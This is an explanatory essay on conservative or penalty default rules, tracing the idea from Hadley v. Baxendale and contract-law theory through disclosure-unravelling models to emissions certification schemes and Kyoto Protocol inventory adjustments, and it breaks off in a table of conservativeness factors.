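# Conservative defaults as penalty rules: whether unfavourable assumptions make parties report better data

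## Where the idea comes from: contract law and Hadley v. Baxendale

A penalty default is a rule that assumes something unfavourable about a party until that party supplies better information. Legal scholars worked out the idea for contracts in the late 1980s, but regulators face a similar problem whenever they rely on figures that only the regulated party can produce. A factory that owes a charge on its emissions may report no figure, or one that the regulator has good reason to doubt. The regulator still has to use some number, because leaving the figure blank would mean charging nothing.

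Suppose the charge is £1 a tonne and comparable factories emit between 60 and 150 tonnes a year, with an average of 100. If the regulator enters 100, a neutral best guess, for factories that don't report, every factory that emits more than 100 tonnes pays less by not reporting. If the regulator enters 150, an unfavourable assumption, almost every factory pays more by not reporting, and one that cannot measure its emissions will probably pay too much. A fine for bad reporting punishes the failure but doesn't give the regulator a number, so the regulator must still choose between 100 and 150.

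A default rule applies unless the parties, or the reporting party, replace it. Craswell (1998) points out in *Contract Law*, an encyclopedia survey of the theory, that some default is unavoidable, because no real contract covers every contingency and a court that refused to enforce incomplete contracts would itself be applying a harsh default. Lawmakers set a majoritarian default at what most parties would have chosen, so that those parties don't have to write the term themselves. They set a penalty default against a party's interest, so that the party reveals information in order to escape it.

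A rebuttable presumption is a fact the law assumes until the affected party proves otherwise. Contracting parties can escape a default by agreeing on something else, but rebutting a presumption takes evidence. The regulator's 150 tonnes is a penalty default that also resembles a presumption, because the factory can displace it by proving a lower figure. It is also a conservative estimate, chosen so that any error is likely to count against the reporting party.

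### The miller and the carrier

Scholars use *Hadley v. Baxendale*, decided by the English Court of Exchequer in 1854, to explain penalty defaults. A steam-powered mill in Gloucester stopped when its crankshaft broke. The engine's makers, in Greenwich, needed the broken shaft as a pattern for a new one, so the millers paid the carriers Pickford & Co. £2 4s. to take it there. The carriers promised next-day delivery but, through neglect, delivered it late. As a result, the new shaft arrived several days late, and the millers sued for the profits they lost during the delay. A jury awarded them damages, and the carriers asked for a new trial.

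The court granted a new trial and laid down a rule for the jury. A party that breaks a contract owes damages for losses that arise naturally from the breach, and for losses that both sides could reasonably have contemplated when they made the contract. The second category covers extra losses from special circumstances if the injured party communicated those circumstances. If the other side knew nothing of them, it owes only for the losses such a breach would ordinarily cause. Baron Alderson, who delivered the judgment, excluded the lost profits because most millers who send off a broken shaft do not lose profits as a result. A miller might own a spare shaft or have other machinery out of order.

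Alderson also gave a reason that interested later economists more than his remarks about ordinary millers. He said that if the carriers had known of the special circumstances, the parties could have agreed special terms about damages, and that depriving the carriers of that chance would be unjust. A carrier who knows that a whole mill depends on one parcel can charge more, take more care or decline the job.

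What the carriers were told remains in dispute. The published report states that the millers' servant told the carriers' clerk that the mill had stopped and that the shaft must be sent immediately, but Alderson wrote as if the carriers had learned only that the shaft was broken and that the customers were millers. *Case brief*, Whitney's course notes, collects attempts to reconcile the two. An English court in 1949 called the report misleading on this point. A commentator in the 1930s suggested that the clerk had not heard that the shaft was the sole cause of the stoppage or that there was no spare. The legal historian Richard Danzig found evidence both ways and noted that the law of the time may have required notice to Baxendale himself, or at least to someone more senior than a receiving clerk. If either of the last two explanations is right, the millers gave some notice but did not escape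 the default, because they told the clerk too little or told the wrong person. Any rule meant to draw out information has to specify what must be disclosed and to whom.

### Why a limit on damages might make the miller speak

The modern reading comes from Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner's *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), which introduced the term "penalty default", according to Adler's *The Questionable Ascent of Hadley v. Baxendale* (1999). Until then, most theorists had explained gaps in contracts by the cost of drafting. Parties leave out unlikely contingencies because writing them down is not worth the trouble, and a court should fill the gap with whatever the parties would have written. Ayres and Gertner added that sometimes one party has thought of the contingency but keeps quiet because raising it would reveal something that changes the price. A court can give that party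 a reason to talk by filling the gap with a term it dislikes, whereas the fair and sensible term would reward its silence.

Their plainest example is a contract for the sale of goods that omits the quantity. American courts supply a reasonable price when the contract omits one, but they enforce nothing when it omits the quantity, which makes the default quantity zero. Hardly any buyer and seller would choose a contract for zero goods, so the rule pushes both of them to write the quantity down. This takes almost no effort at the time, whereas a court would find the quantity very hard to reconstruct later.

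The rule in *Hadley* puts pressure to disclose on one side only. In a simple example, 20 of 100 shippers lose £1,000 if a delivery is late, and the other 80 lose £100. Carriers cannot tell them apart, and competition holds prices down to expected cost. Ordinary carriage costs £10 and arrives late one time in ten. Special care costs another £30 and reduces late deliveries to one in fifty. It is well worth £30 for a high-loss shipper, whose expected loss falls from £100 to £20, but not for a low-loss shipper, whose expected loss falls from £10 to £2.

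If the law makes carriers pay full damages, a high-loss shipper gains nothing by disclosing its potential losses. If it stays silent, it pays £38, the price for an average shipper, and can still recover its full loss. If the law limits damages to the ordinary £100 unless the shipper has declared more, a high-loss shipper has a reason to declare, because it could otherwise recover only £100.

| Rule | Choice of the high-loss shipper | Price it pays | Expected loss left uncovered | Its total cost | Total cost to a low-loss shipper |
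|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full damages | Stays silent | £38 | £0 | £38 | £38 |
| Damages limited to £100 | Stays silent | £20 | £90 | £110 | £20 |
| Damages limited to £100 | Declares its loss | £60 | £0 | £60 | £20 |

Under the limit, a high-loss shipper saves £50 by declaring, so it will declare unless declaring costs more than that. Carriers then give special care to exactly the twenty parcels that need it, and the total cost across all 100 shippers falls from £3,800 to £2,800. High-loss shippers are worse off, at £60 instead of £38, because low-loss shippers no longer subsidise them. Economists call the first outcome, in which everybody pays one price, a pooling equilibrium, and the second, in which the two groups reveal themselves and pay different prices, a separating equilibrium.

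### Who speaks, and what speaking costs

The calculation so far assumes that only high-loss shippers can declare their type. *Contract Remedies* (Posner, 1997), a survey by the law professor Eric Posner, explains why that assumption favours the *Hadley* rule. Under full damages, low-loss shippers are overpaying, at £38 for a service that costs £20 to provide to them, and they can offer to accept a £100 cap in return for a lower price. Once they do, a carrier knows that the remaining shippers are high-loss and takes special care with their goods. Both rules can therefore sort the shippers, but they differ in which group has to declare. If each declaration costs £2, the limited rule costs £40 in declarations (twenty high-loss shippers) and the full-damages rule costs £160 (eighty low-loss ones). If the proportions were reversed, the full-damages rule would cost less. Posner saw no reason to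 think that low-loss parties generally outnumber high-loss ones, and concluded that the argument about information does not clearly favour either rule.

Lucian Bebchuk and Steven Shavell modelled the same problem formally in 1991 and found, less intuitively, that the limited rule can produce too much disclosure. Suppose the example instead has fifty shippers in each group and a declaration costs £35. Under full damages, nobody declares. The average shipper has enough at stake that carriers take special care with every parcel, which wastes £22 on each low-loss shipper, or £1,100 in all. Under the limited rule, each high-loss shipper still saves £50 by declaring, so all fifty pay the £35, and society spends £1,750 on declarations to avoid £1,100 of waste. Each shipper compares its own £50 saving with its own £35 cost and ignores how little declarations improve carriers' care overall. The information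 can also be useless to the party that receives it, as in Craswell's example of a mass-market seller who cannot practicably adjust prices or precautions for individual buyers.

Whether the benefits of the *Hadley* rule outweigh its costs is an empirical question, and there is little evidence. In *Empirically Assessing Hadley v. Baxendale*, Geis (2005) used marketing data on how much people would pay for a can of Coca-Cola, a piece of pound cake and an ergonomic pen to estimate how buyers' valuations are distributed. He then simulated each rule many times under varying assumptions about the other costs. The *Hadley* rule performed better in all three markets. The result reverses if high-value buyers face much higher bargaining costs, if most of the gains from better information go to low-value buyers, or if high-value buyers are much more likely to suffer unusual losses. Geis also assumed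 perfect competition throughout. The study answers Posner's complaint that nobody could measure buyers' valuations. It is much weaker evidence that people disclose, because Geis simulated disclosure and did not observe any buyer deciding whether to speak.

### Parties that stay silent anyway

The standard model assumes that a high-loss shipper differs from a low-loss one only in how much it loses when a delivery is late. Adler objects that a high-loss shipper is often also more likely to suffer a loss, including losses small enough to fall under the ordinary limit. If it declares its special risk, it gains cover for the exceptional loss, but it also reveals that it will claim more often, and the carrier will charge for that too. A shipper that stays silent avoids this extra charge, so it receives a subsidy even under a penalty default, and it may prefer the subsidy to the cover.

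This can happen with different numbers. Suppose deliveries are late one time in ten, as before, and damages are limited to £100. Each of twenty risky shippers loses £120 whenever a delivery is late. Each of eighty safe shippers loses £100 in one out of ten late deliveries and nothing in the others. Special care now costs £6. Leaving aside the basic cost of carriage, a risky shipper that stays silent pays £2.80 towards the carrier's average liability and bears an average of £2 in uncovered loss, for a total of £4.80. If it discloses its higher losses, it pays £8.40, the full cost of careful carriage and complete cover. It therefore stays silent even though disclosure itself is free, and the carrier doesn't take special care, which would have saved £3.60 more than it cost. This result depends on the safe shippers keeping the default terms. If they bargained for still lower damages and a lower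 price, the pool would break up, starting with them.

In *Reconsidering Contractual Liability and the Incentive to Reveal Information*, Bebchuk and Shavell (1999) replied that Adler had extended their model rather than overturned it, and that lawmakers should still consider the effects on information. Adler agrees that a penalty default can be the best rule in principle, but doubts that a lawmaker can know enough about the size of the subsidy to tell when it is. The exchange does show that a penalty default may fail even when disclosure is easy, because the party deciding whether to disclose also considers what the other side will do with the information.

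Market power raises the same worry for a different reason. If the carrier is a monopolist, a shipper that reveals how much it depends on prompt delivery can expect to be charged more, regardless of what the extra care costs. Posner's survey includes models in which high-value shippers sometimes stay silent under the *Hadley* rule and accept poor cover.

Other scholars have asked why parties keep default terms that suit them badly even when they have nothing to hide. The usual answer is that drafting a replacement costs too much. Omri Ben-Shahar and John Pottow argued in *On the Stickiness of Default Rules* (2006) that defaults can stick even when a new clause costs nothing to write, because proposing an unfamiliar term makes the other party suspicious. A supplier might wonder, for example, why a customer wants special wording about late delivery. A party that expects this suspicion may prefer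 a bad but familiar default. Craswell mentions a more ordinary risk, that the parties forget to replace the default and are then bound by a term that was not designed to suit anyone.

Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2021) point out that people may also leave a default without the information they need to make that decision, because the information is expensive. They call such defaults "slippery". Leaving a default therefore does not prove that a party had better information.

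Insurance law has something like a penalty default, but it seems to give insurers only a weak incentive. Courts read ambiguous wording in a policy against the insurer that drafted it, which ought to encourage clear drafting. Boardman (2013), in *Penalty Default Rules in Insurance Law*, argues that insurers hardly mind as long as the rule affects all their competitors equally and policyholders ultimately pay for it. On this account, the severity of a default matters less than whether a firm can gain an advantage over its rivals by avoiding it.

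### Whether contract law contains any penalty defaults

In 2006 Posner went further than he had in his survey, with an article titled *There Are No Penalty Default Rules in Contract Law*. It appeared in a symposium issue on default rules (*Florida State University Law Review*, Volume 33, Issue 3), along with a reply from Ayres, *Ya-Huh: There Are and Should Be Penalty Defaults*. In a third piece, the economist Eric Maskin left aside what courts do and asked whether penalty defaults have a sound theoretical rationale. Ayres read Maskin as denying that they are efficient, and set out to answer both critics.

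*Hadley* shows why the descriptive question is hard to settle. If most shippers face ordinary losses, most would have chosen to limit damages to the ordinary loss in return for a lower price. The rule is then a majoritarian default for most shippers, even though it is also a penalty default for the few with unusual losses. Alderson's remarks about the "great multitude" of millers fit the majoritarian account at least as well. The zero-quantity rule is a better example for Ayres, since it is hard to name a majority that would want it. A sceptic could still explain that rule by its ease of administration. Craswell notes that lawmakers sometimes pick a default simply for that reason when they cannot work out the efficient term, and a court with no means of guessing the quantity is in that position.

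Ayres had complained in an earlier exchange that Posner was attacking a straw man, because leading scholars no longer used economics to predict what legal doctrine contains. That reply has some force here, since whether Victorian judges meant to make millers disclose information has no bearing on whether a modern rule would do so. But because of the dispute, a lawmaker who wants to copy penalty defaults from contract law cannot point to a long and agreed record of their working there, and has to look for evidence in fields where officials set unfavourable defaults on purpose.

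### From a bargain to a regulator's number

Environmental law was among the first of those fields to attract attention. Bradley Karkkainen's *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation*, in the same Florida State University Law Review symposium, describes "regulatory penalty defaults", which apply only if a regulated firm fails to make satisfactory arrangements of its own, and which give the firm a reason to produce information. Reviewers of national emission inventories under the Kyoto Protocol used a numerical version, replacing missing data with deliberately unfavourable estimates.

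When the idea moves from contracts to regulation, the information goes to a public body that neither quotes a price nor offers anything in exchange. A shipper that discloses a large potential loss pays more but gets better care and fuller cover, whereas a factory that discloses high emissions just pays more. The incentive to disclose therefore applies to different parties. In *Hadley*, the unusually costly customer has a reason to speak, while under a default of 150 tonnes the cleaner factories do. As they report, the silent ones look worse and worse, a process economists call unravelling. A factory that emits 170 tonnes will say nothing, because it pays less under the default than it would if it reported.

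Because the default is a number, a regulator can also make it as severe as it likes, which is harder for a court choosing between two rules about damages. But a higher number may not bring in better data, because the factory can lie. A factory that understates its emissions saves money on every tonne, whereas a shipper has little to gain from inventing a huge potential loss, because it would pay a higher price for cover and would still have to prove its loss in court.

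Let D be the default, T the factory's true emissions, m the cost of measuring them properly and F a false, lower figure, with the charge still at £1 a tonne. Silence costs D, an honest report costs T + m, and a false report that nobody checks costs F. The factory prefers honesty to silence when T + m is less than D, and honesty to lying when T + m is less than F, so the default does not affect the choice between honesty and lying. Suppose the default is 150 tonnes, true emissions are 100 tonnes, measuring costs £20 and the false figure is 80 tonnes. Silence then costs £150, an honest report £120 and a false report £80. Raising the default to 200 tonnes increases the cost of silence to £200, but the false report is still £40 cheaper than the honest one.

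Checking changes this, provided that the regulator applies the default to reports that fail the check as well as to missing ones. If the regulator catches a false report with probability q and then charges the default, lying costs (1 − q)F + qD on average. With a default of 150, the factory prefers honesty once the chance of detection exceeds about 57 per cent. With a default of 200, the threshold falls to about 33 per cent. A severe default can make up for some weakness in verification, but without any verification it only leads parties that would have stayed silent to report whatever figure suits them.

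An authority faces the same choice of number with training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Developers know this total far better than any outside body does, and some laws, including the EU AI Act, attach extra duties to models whose total passes a threshold. If the authority receives no declaration, or receives one just under the threshold that it cannot confirm, it has to decide what total to assume.

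## When silence is costly enough to make a party disclose

A factory's choice between silence and an honest report works the same way at any rate of charge. Let x be a party's true value, t the charge on each unit, c the cost of proving x, and D the default, as before. The party discloses when

t(D − x) > c

The left side is what the party saves by replacing the default with its true value. Dividing by t shows that the party discloses when its true value is more than c/t below the default. If proof costs £20 and the charge is £100 a tonne, a factory discloses only if its emissions are more than 0.2 tonnes below the default. Doubling the charge or halving the cost of proof would halve that margin.

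A party just below the default stays silent and overpays slightly, because proving its true figure would cost more than it would save. Parties above the default stay silent even if proof is free, so a default set at the population average understates their figures.

Suppose 100 factories have emissions spread evenly from 1 to 3 tonnes, averaging 2. If no factory could disclose, a default of 2 would give the right total, since the overcharges on clean factories would cancel the undercharges on dirty ones. If every factory can prove its emissions for free, the 50 that emit less than 2 tonnes do so, and they average 1.5. The other 50 stay silent and are charged for 2 tonnes each, though they average 2.5. The regulator's total falls to 175 tonnes while true emissions remain at 200, because the silent factories are undercounted by 25 tonnes.

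### Revising the default

A regulator that knows the true total can correct this. It subtracts the 75 tonnes that the first 50 factories proved, divides the remaining 125 among the 50 silent ones, and raises the default to 2.5. Another 25 factories now gain by disclosing. The last 25 average 2.75, so the default rises to that level, and each further round halves the gap between the default and 3. When proof costs the equivalent of 0.2 tonnes, the default rises in the same way at first but stops before reaching 3.

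| Round | Default, free proof | Average of the silent | Default, proof costs 0.2 | Factories that stay silent | Average of the silent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 2.00 | above 1.80 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 2.50 | 2.75 | 2.40 | above 2.20 | 2.60 |
| 3 | 2.75 | 2.88 | 2.60 | above 2.40 | 2.70 |
| 4 | 2.88 | 2.94 | 2.70 | above 2.50 | 2.75 |
| End point | 3.00 | none silent | 2.80 | above 2.60 | 2.80 |

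For this even spread, the default settles at 3 − c/t, and factories above 3 − 2c/t stay silent. At a cost of 0.2, 20 of the 100 factories therefore stay silent. At a cost of 0.5, 50 do, and at a cost of 1, all of them do.

The final default of 2.8 equals the silent group's true average, so it is not a conservative estimate for that group. It is unfavourable only to the group's cleaner members, and in each earlier round the cleaner members were the ones that disclosed. A regulator can therefore get most of the data by using a true average as the default, provided it averages only the silent parties. To get the last 20 factories to disclose, it would have to set the default above 3.2, a figure higher than any factory's emissions. Any factory that could not measure its emissions would then pay on that figure too.

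### Why silence unravels, and what stops it

Buyers and sellers can reach the same result without a regulator. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (1981) and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* (1981) set out the argument. Suppose sellers can prove the quality of their goods for free and cannot lie about it. The seller with the best goods proves their quality. Buyers then know a silent seller has worse goods, so the next-best seller gains by disclosing too, and so on down to the worst, who has nothing to gain either way. In Milgrom's model, buyers expect any product information that a salesman withholds to be unfavourable. They can work through all these steps at once, so the market doesn't need several rounds.

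If this always worked, nobody would need disclosure laws. Later economists found several reasons why it stops.

Boyan Jovanovic, in 1982, and Robert Verrecchia, in 1983, added a cost of disclosure. A seller of middling quality may then stay silent because proof would cost more than it would add to the price. Buyers therefore think less badly of silence, which benefits the worst sellers. The 20 silent factories in the example are in this position.

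Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unravelling can also stop when proof is free, if some parties lack the data and outsiders cannot tell which. Suppose that 10 out of 90 factories have no measurements, that their emissions average 2 tonnes like everyone else's, and that the regulator again charges silent factories on the silent average. The default settles at 2.5 tonnes. Of the 80 factories with data, the 20 that emit more than 2.5 tonnes stay silent. They average 2.75 tonnes, which brings the average for all 30 silent factories to 2.5. The factories without data are charged for half a tonne more than they emit, on average, and this excess covers what the other 20 avoid paying. Raising the default to 3 tonnes would make those 20 disclose, but the factories without data would then be charged for 3 tonnes while emitting 2 on average.

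In Dye's model, chance determines whether a firm has data, but a factory can often choose whether to buy a meter, and a higher default makes the meter more valuable. Suppose a factory knows only that it emits between 1 and 3 tonnes, and that it can withhold a bad reading. With a default of 2 tonnes, the meter saves it the charge on 0.25 tonnes on average. With a default of 3 tonnes, it saves the charge on a full tonne on average. Raising the default by half therefore makes measurement four times as valuable for this factory. This is the best argument for a harsh default, and it depends on the factory being able to get the data at a tolerable price.

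Unravelling also fails if people aren't suspicious enough of silence. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, tested this with a game. A sender saw a whole number from 1 to 5 and could either report it truthfully to a receiver or stay silent. The receiver then guessed the number, earning more for a more accurate guess, while the sender earned more for a higher one. If everybody reasoned like Milgrom's buyers, senders would report every number above 1, and receivers would guess 1 when the sender stayed silent.

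Senders showed the favourable numbers but withheld the unfavourable ones, and many receivers were not sceptical enough when they saw nothing. The senders seem to have withheld numbers knowingly, because how much they withheld was closely related to what they expected receivers to guess, and those expectations were accurate on average. A sender holding a 2 loses nothing by staying silent if receivers then guess 2 or more. Jin and colleagues found this lack of scepticism where receivers did not get repeated feedback, so people who see many cases and learn the truth about each may do better. The game is also much simpler than a filing to a regulator.

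A receiver who ignored the sender's choice would guess 3, the average of all five numbers. A written default removes this weakness by replacing the reader's inference with a rule, so the official handling the file doesn't have to be suspicious, or to justify suspicion of a particular firm. The drawback is that a figure in a regulation stays the same until somebody amends it, whereas a sensible buyer grows more suspicious as other sellers disclose. A regulator that leaves the default at 2 after the cleaner factories have disclosed makes the same mistake as the receiver who guesses 3.

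### Firms that certify or pay the average

*Adverse Selection as a Policy Instrument* (Cicala, Hémous and Olsen, 2023) is the fullest treatment of a default that changes as parties disclose. In it, the government deliberately uses adverse selection, the tendency of the worst risks to remain in a pool when the better ones can leave. Economists usually want governments to prevent this.

The government knows an industry's total emissions and each firm's output, but not each firm's emissions. Each firm can either pay for certification and then pay tax on its verified emissions, or pay a tax on each unit of output, set at the average emission rate of the firms that did not certify. A firm certifies when its profit under the emissions tax, minus the cost of certification, exceeds its profit under the output tax. This is the condition t(D − x) > c, except that the firm also adjusts how much it produces.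 Because the cost of certifying a site is roughly fixed, a large producer has more reason to certify than a small one with the same emission rate.

After each round, the government subtracts certified emissions from the known total and recalculates the average for the remaining firms, as in the factory example. It does not need to know in advance how emissions vary across firms.

Society gains because production shifts towards cleaner firms, which now pay less tax, and because certified firms have a reason to cut their emissions. An uncertified firm has no such reason, because its tax depends on the group's average emissions rather than its own. A default may therefore produce a reasonable total without making uncertified firms any cleaner.

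Cicala and colleagues calculate how much is lost when some firms stay silent. If the tax is small and firms cannot cut emissions, the share of the gain from full information that the scheme captures equals the variance of the emission rates on which firms are taxed, divided by the variance of their true rates. The cost of certification reduces this gain. In the factory example, the scheme captures 87.5 per cent of the gain with half the factories silent, and more than 99 per cent with a fifth silent. The last disclosures add almost nothing because the remaining factories hardly differ.

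Certification still costs money. When a firm certifies, much of the tax it saves shifts to uncertified firms. Similarly, shippers in Bebchuk and Shavell's model paid to declare even when society gained little. Cicala and colleagues conclude that firms certify too much when certification is costly, and that the government should discourage them with a fee equal to the tax saved by the last firm to certify. Complete disclosure is the right goal only if proof costs nothing or the silent firms still differ greatly.

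#### Methane from oil and gas fields

Methane emissions differ greatly between well sites. The study covers the Permian Basin of Texas and New Mexico, which produces about 30 per cent of American oil and 10 per cent of American natural gas. In a random sample of wells, 15 per cent of sites released 70 per cent of the methane, while emissions were too low to detect in nearly a third of the measurements. The researchers combined such measurements with production records for wells drilled in 2019, and valued the harm from methane at $1,500 a tonne.

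| Wells drilled in 2019, effects over eight years | Output tax at the average rate | Tax on each site's own emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Change in methane | −4% | −80% |
| Net gain to society, before certification costs | $0.06 billion | $1.27 billion |

The 95 per cent interval for the larger gain is wide, from $0.57 billion to $2.80 billion. The 80 per cent figure also comes from an approximation. When Cicala and colleagues solved the model exactly, under particular assumptions about drilling and clean-up costs, methane fell by about 54 per cent, though the net gain was almost the same at $1.20 billion. The lower figure is easier to believe because Aldy, Reinhardt and Stavins (2025) found in *Methane Abatement Costs in the Oil and Gas Industry* that halving emissions would be relatively cheap but that costs may rise sharply once cuts exceed 60 to 80 per cent.

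The rounds matter more here than in the even example. With the default at the average for all wells, about 65 per cent of sites would certify in the first round, but the scheme would achieve hardly more than the plain output tax, because those sites would have little methane to cut and the dirty ones would keep paying at the old average. The first revision of the default would bring in another 20 per cent of sites and gains of about $300 million. Further revisions would continue until only the dirtiest sites remained, and even those would certify, since a certified site can lower its bill by fixing its leaks. A high rate of disclosure is thus a poor measure of success, because a regulator that never revised the default would have data on two-thirds of the sites but almost no reduction in methane.

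Certification looks affordable because the estimated gain, about $425,000 a site, is well above the cost. Cicala and colleagues put that cost at no more than about $100,000, even with monthly inspections for eight years and $40,000 of equipment.

All of this is calculated rather than observed, because no government has run the scheme on an oil field. In 2021 the US House of Representatives passed a package that included a methane fee based on the idea. But the programme Congress eventually enacted was mandatory and calculated emissions by applying standard leak rates to the type and number of machines on a site, so an operator with a leaking valve would owe the same as one with a sound valve of the same model.

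#### Imported steel

When a government taxes imports, foreign producers can avoid the default by selling elsewhere. Cicala and colleagues model Brazilian steel exports to the rich countries of the OECD, assuming that the OECD taxes carbon at $51 a tonne and Brazil does not. Brazilian blast furnaces emit 2.07 tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, and electric arc furnaces, which melt scrap, emit 0.46, so the two kinds of plant would owe very different amounts if they proved their emissions.

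A border charge set at the Brazilian average would produce a gain of $714 million compared with a carbon tax inside the OECD alone. Letting exporters certify freely would reduce this gain by about $6 million. Clean producers would certify and export, and this shift in production would bring a gain of $150 million. But the dirtiest producers would expand to supply Brazil, where they pay nothing, and this "backfilling", as the study calls it, would cost $228 million. With the best certification fee, the loss from backfilling would shrink to $10 million and the total gain would rise to $866 million, about 71 per cent of the gain from a worldwide carbon tax. Emissions would fall by 11.1 million tonnes, compared with 5.6 million under the border charge without certification.

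Cicala and colleagues present the steel numbers as a proof of concept and an indication of orders of magnitude. The ranking of policies is fragile, since unrestricted certification would no longer do worse than the plain charge if cutting emissions cost 25 per cent less. A more durable lesson is that the condition t(D − x) > c depends on a silent party actually paying tD. A party that can move its business beyond the regulator's reach pays nothing, and a higher default gives it more reason to leave. This matters for the EU's carbon border charge, which has a similar structure.

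### What the model needs

For enough parties, the gap between the default and the true value must exceed the cost of proving that value. The regulator has some control over both. The model also requires a default that no reporting party can influence and a disclosure that somebody can verify.

Cicala and colleagues secure the first of these by assuming that every firm is too small to affect the average. Suppose instead that one company owns the last two silent factories, which emit 2.6 and 3 tonnes. If both stay silent, the default is their average, 2.8, and the company pays on 5.6 tonnes. If it certifies the cleaner one, the default for the other rises to 3, and the company still pays on 5.6 tonnes, plus the cost of proof, so it has no reason to disclose. Disclosure saves a company money under this kind of default only by shifting the charge to other companies, so unravelling weakens as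 an industry becomes more concentrated. A fixed default, or one drawn from other countries or industries, avoids this problem, but the regulator then has to find the right number some other way.

The total has to be independent of the parties too. In the model, the government learns it from aggregate accounts or from pollution in the surrounding air. A small error in that total can stop disclosure early, because the regulator spreads the whole error over the few parties that remain silent. In the example with free proof, suppose the regulator believes the 100 factories emit 196 tonnes when they emit 200. The default then stops at 2.6, and 20 factories with a true average of 2.8 stay silent. This 2 per cent error reduces disclosure as much as a cost of proof of 0.2 tonnes. For methane the errors could be far larger. Cicala and colleagues cite estimates from remote sensing that are 3 to 15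 times higher than the emissions recorded in the federal reporting programme. A regulator that took its total from that programme would set the default much too low.

### When a party can invent its figure

A default does not protect against false reports if nobody checks them. Parties whose true values are above the default had stayed silent, but they now have the most to gain from reporting falsely.

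False reports also distort the default for everybody else. In the example of the 100 factories, with free proof and a default of 2 tonnes, the 50 cleanest report honestly, for a total of 75 tonnes. The 25 factories that emit between 2 and 2.5 tonnes then each claim to emit 1.5, which adds 37.5 tonnes to the reported total instead of the true 56.25. The regulator subtracts both sums from 200 and divides the remaining 87.5 tonnes among the last 25 factories, so their default becomes 3.5, when their true average is 2.75. Because the default now overstates their emissions, these factories have a stronger reason to lie in the next round. No factory emits more than 3 tonnes, so an average of 3.5 is impossible and alerts the regulator that some reports are false. It can't tell which ones without inspecting them, and it would notice nothing if it had built its total from the same reports.

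Cicala and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only verified reports. In their analysis of the best policy, a firm can pass itself off as dirtier than it is, but not as cleaner. They also consider replacing verification with government payments that compensate high-emission firms for the profit they give up by telling the truth. They prefer verification partly because those payments would leave firms with no reason to invest in cleaner equipment beforehand.

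In practice, a certifier usually does the verification, and certifiers can be wrong. Drilled, a climate news outlet, investigated a natural gas certification programme with Gas Outlook and The Guardian, using site visits, satellite data and an analysis of the programme's methods. They concluded that the programme may significantly underestimate methane from the facilities it certifies, which include a BP site in the Permian Basin. The European Commission is considering whether exporters may use such certificates to show compliance with the EU's methane rules. If certifiers differ in strictness and operators can choose among them, a higher default makes operators willing to pay more for any certificate, including one from the most lenient certifier.

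## Kyoto Protocol adjustments to national emission inventories

The Kyoto Protocol, a treaty under the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC), limited the greenhouse gas emissions of most developed countries for the five years from 2008 to 2012. A country's limit, called its assigned amount, was a set percentage of its emissions in a base year, usually 1990, multiplied by five. Countries could trade parts of these amounts, so each tonne had a price. Each government compiled its own annual inventory of emissions, from sources as varied as power stations and cattle. A government therefore gained from a low figure for any year from 2008 to 2012 and from a high figure for the base year.

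Article 5.2 of the Protocol requires countries to use estimation methods accepted by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, and provides for adjustments when they don't. An adjustment is an estimate by outside reviewers that replaces a missing or faulty part of a country's inventory. The member countries adopted the detailed rules in Montreal as decision 20/CMP.1, published in UNFCCC's *Report of the Conference of the Parties* (2006).

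The decision requires adjustments to be conservative for the country concerned, meaning that they must not understate its emissions in 2008 to 2012 or overstate its emissions in the base year. Paragraph 6 states explicitly that adjustments are meant to give countries an incentive to provide complete and accurate inventories, whereas scholars still argue about whether the judges in *Hadley* had any such purpose. The same paragraph adds that an adjustment does not replace the duty to report. A country that leaves a gap for the reviewers to fill is therefore breaking a rule, unlike a shipper who says nothing and accepts the ordinary limit on damages.

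### Six weeks to correct a figure

A team of experts from other countries reviews each inventory. Within 25 weeks of the inventory's due date, the team sends the government a list of problems and marks the ones that would need an adjustment. The government then has six weeks to comment and, if asked, supply revised estimates. If problems remain, the team has eight weeks to calculate the adjustments and write a draft report. The government has another four weeks to comment and accept or reject each adjustment. Disputes go to the Protocol's Compliance Committee.

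The six weeks matter most for the incentive, because a government that corrects its figure in that time avoids the adjustment. It knows what the reviewers object to, and often what figure they would prefer. A factory facing a published default also knows what value will apply if it reports nothing, but it cannot correct its answer after an inspector has reviewed it.

Reviewers can start the adjustment procedure when a figure is missing, when the government used the wrong method, or when it explained too little for them to tell whether the method was right. The default therefore applies to figures that fail a check as well as to missing ones, which gives a severe default some power to deter false figures. However, Pulles (2016), in *Did the UNFCCC review process improve the national GHG inventory submissions?*, stresses that reviewers compare inventories with the agreed requirements and don't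 test them against independent measurements. A government that follows an approved method and documents it well is safe from adjustment even if the method suits its industries badly.

Whether a government can later replace an adjusted figure depends on the year the figure covers. If reviewers adjust a figure for 2008 to 2012, the government can replace it with a better one until it submits its 2012 inventory, provided that a later review team accepts the new figure. The adjustment then works like a rebuttable presumption, and the government still has a reason to improve its data years later. If reviewers adjust a base-year figure, the adjusted figure is used to calculate the assigned amount and cannot be replaced. The government therefore has a much stronger reason to report good base-year data by the first deadline, but gains nothing from improving them afterwards.

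### How reviewers calculate the replacement

Reviewers begin with one of the decision's basic adjustment methods. Their first choice is tier 1, the simplest IPCC method, which multiplies a measure of activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by a standard emission factor. If they lack the data for that, they can extend the country's own series from earlier years, with or without using a related statistic. They can also infer the missing emissions from another gas or source in the same inventory, or use average rates from a group of similar countries.

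Reviewers replace only the part of an estimate that is wrong. If a government counted its cattle properly but used a bad figure for methane per animal, they keep the count and replace the methane figure. They prefer national data where these are sound, but under the decision they should not make time-consuming searches for data that the government has not provided. A government with good data in one of its ministries therefore has to find them itself.

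When reviewers use an average from similar countries, they leave out the country under review and, as far as possible, include only countries whose figures passed review. This largely meets the requirement that a party cannot influence its own default. A party has more influence when reviewers extrapolate from its earlier figures, because its government produced those too.

The reviewers start with a neutral estimate and multiply it by a conservativeness factor. The size of the factor depends on how uncertain the IPCC considers that kind of estimate to be. Where the IPCC gives no uncertainty range, experts chose one.

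| Uncertainty of the estimate | Value assigned to the band | Factor for the base year | Factor for 2008–2012 | (1 + U)^0.344 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10% | 7% | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.0235 |
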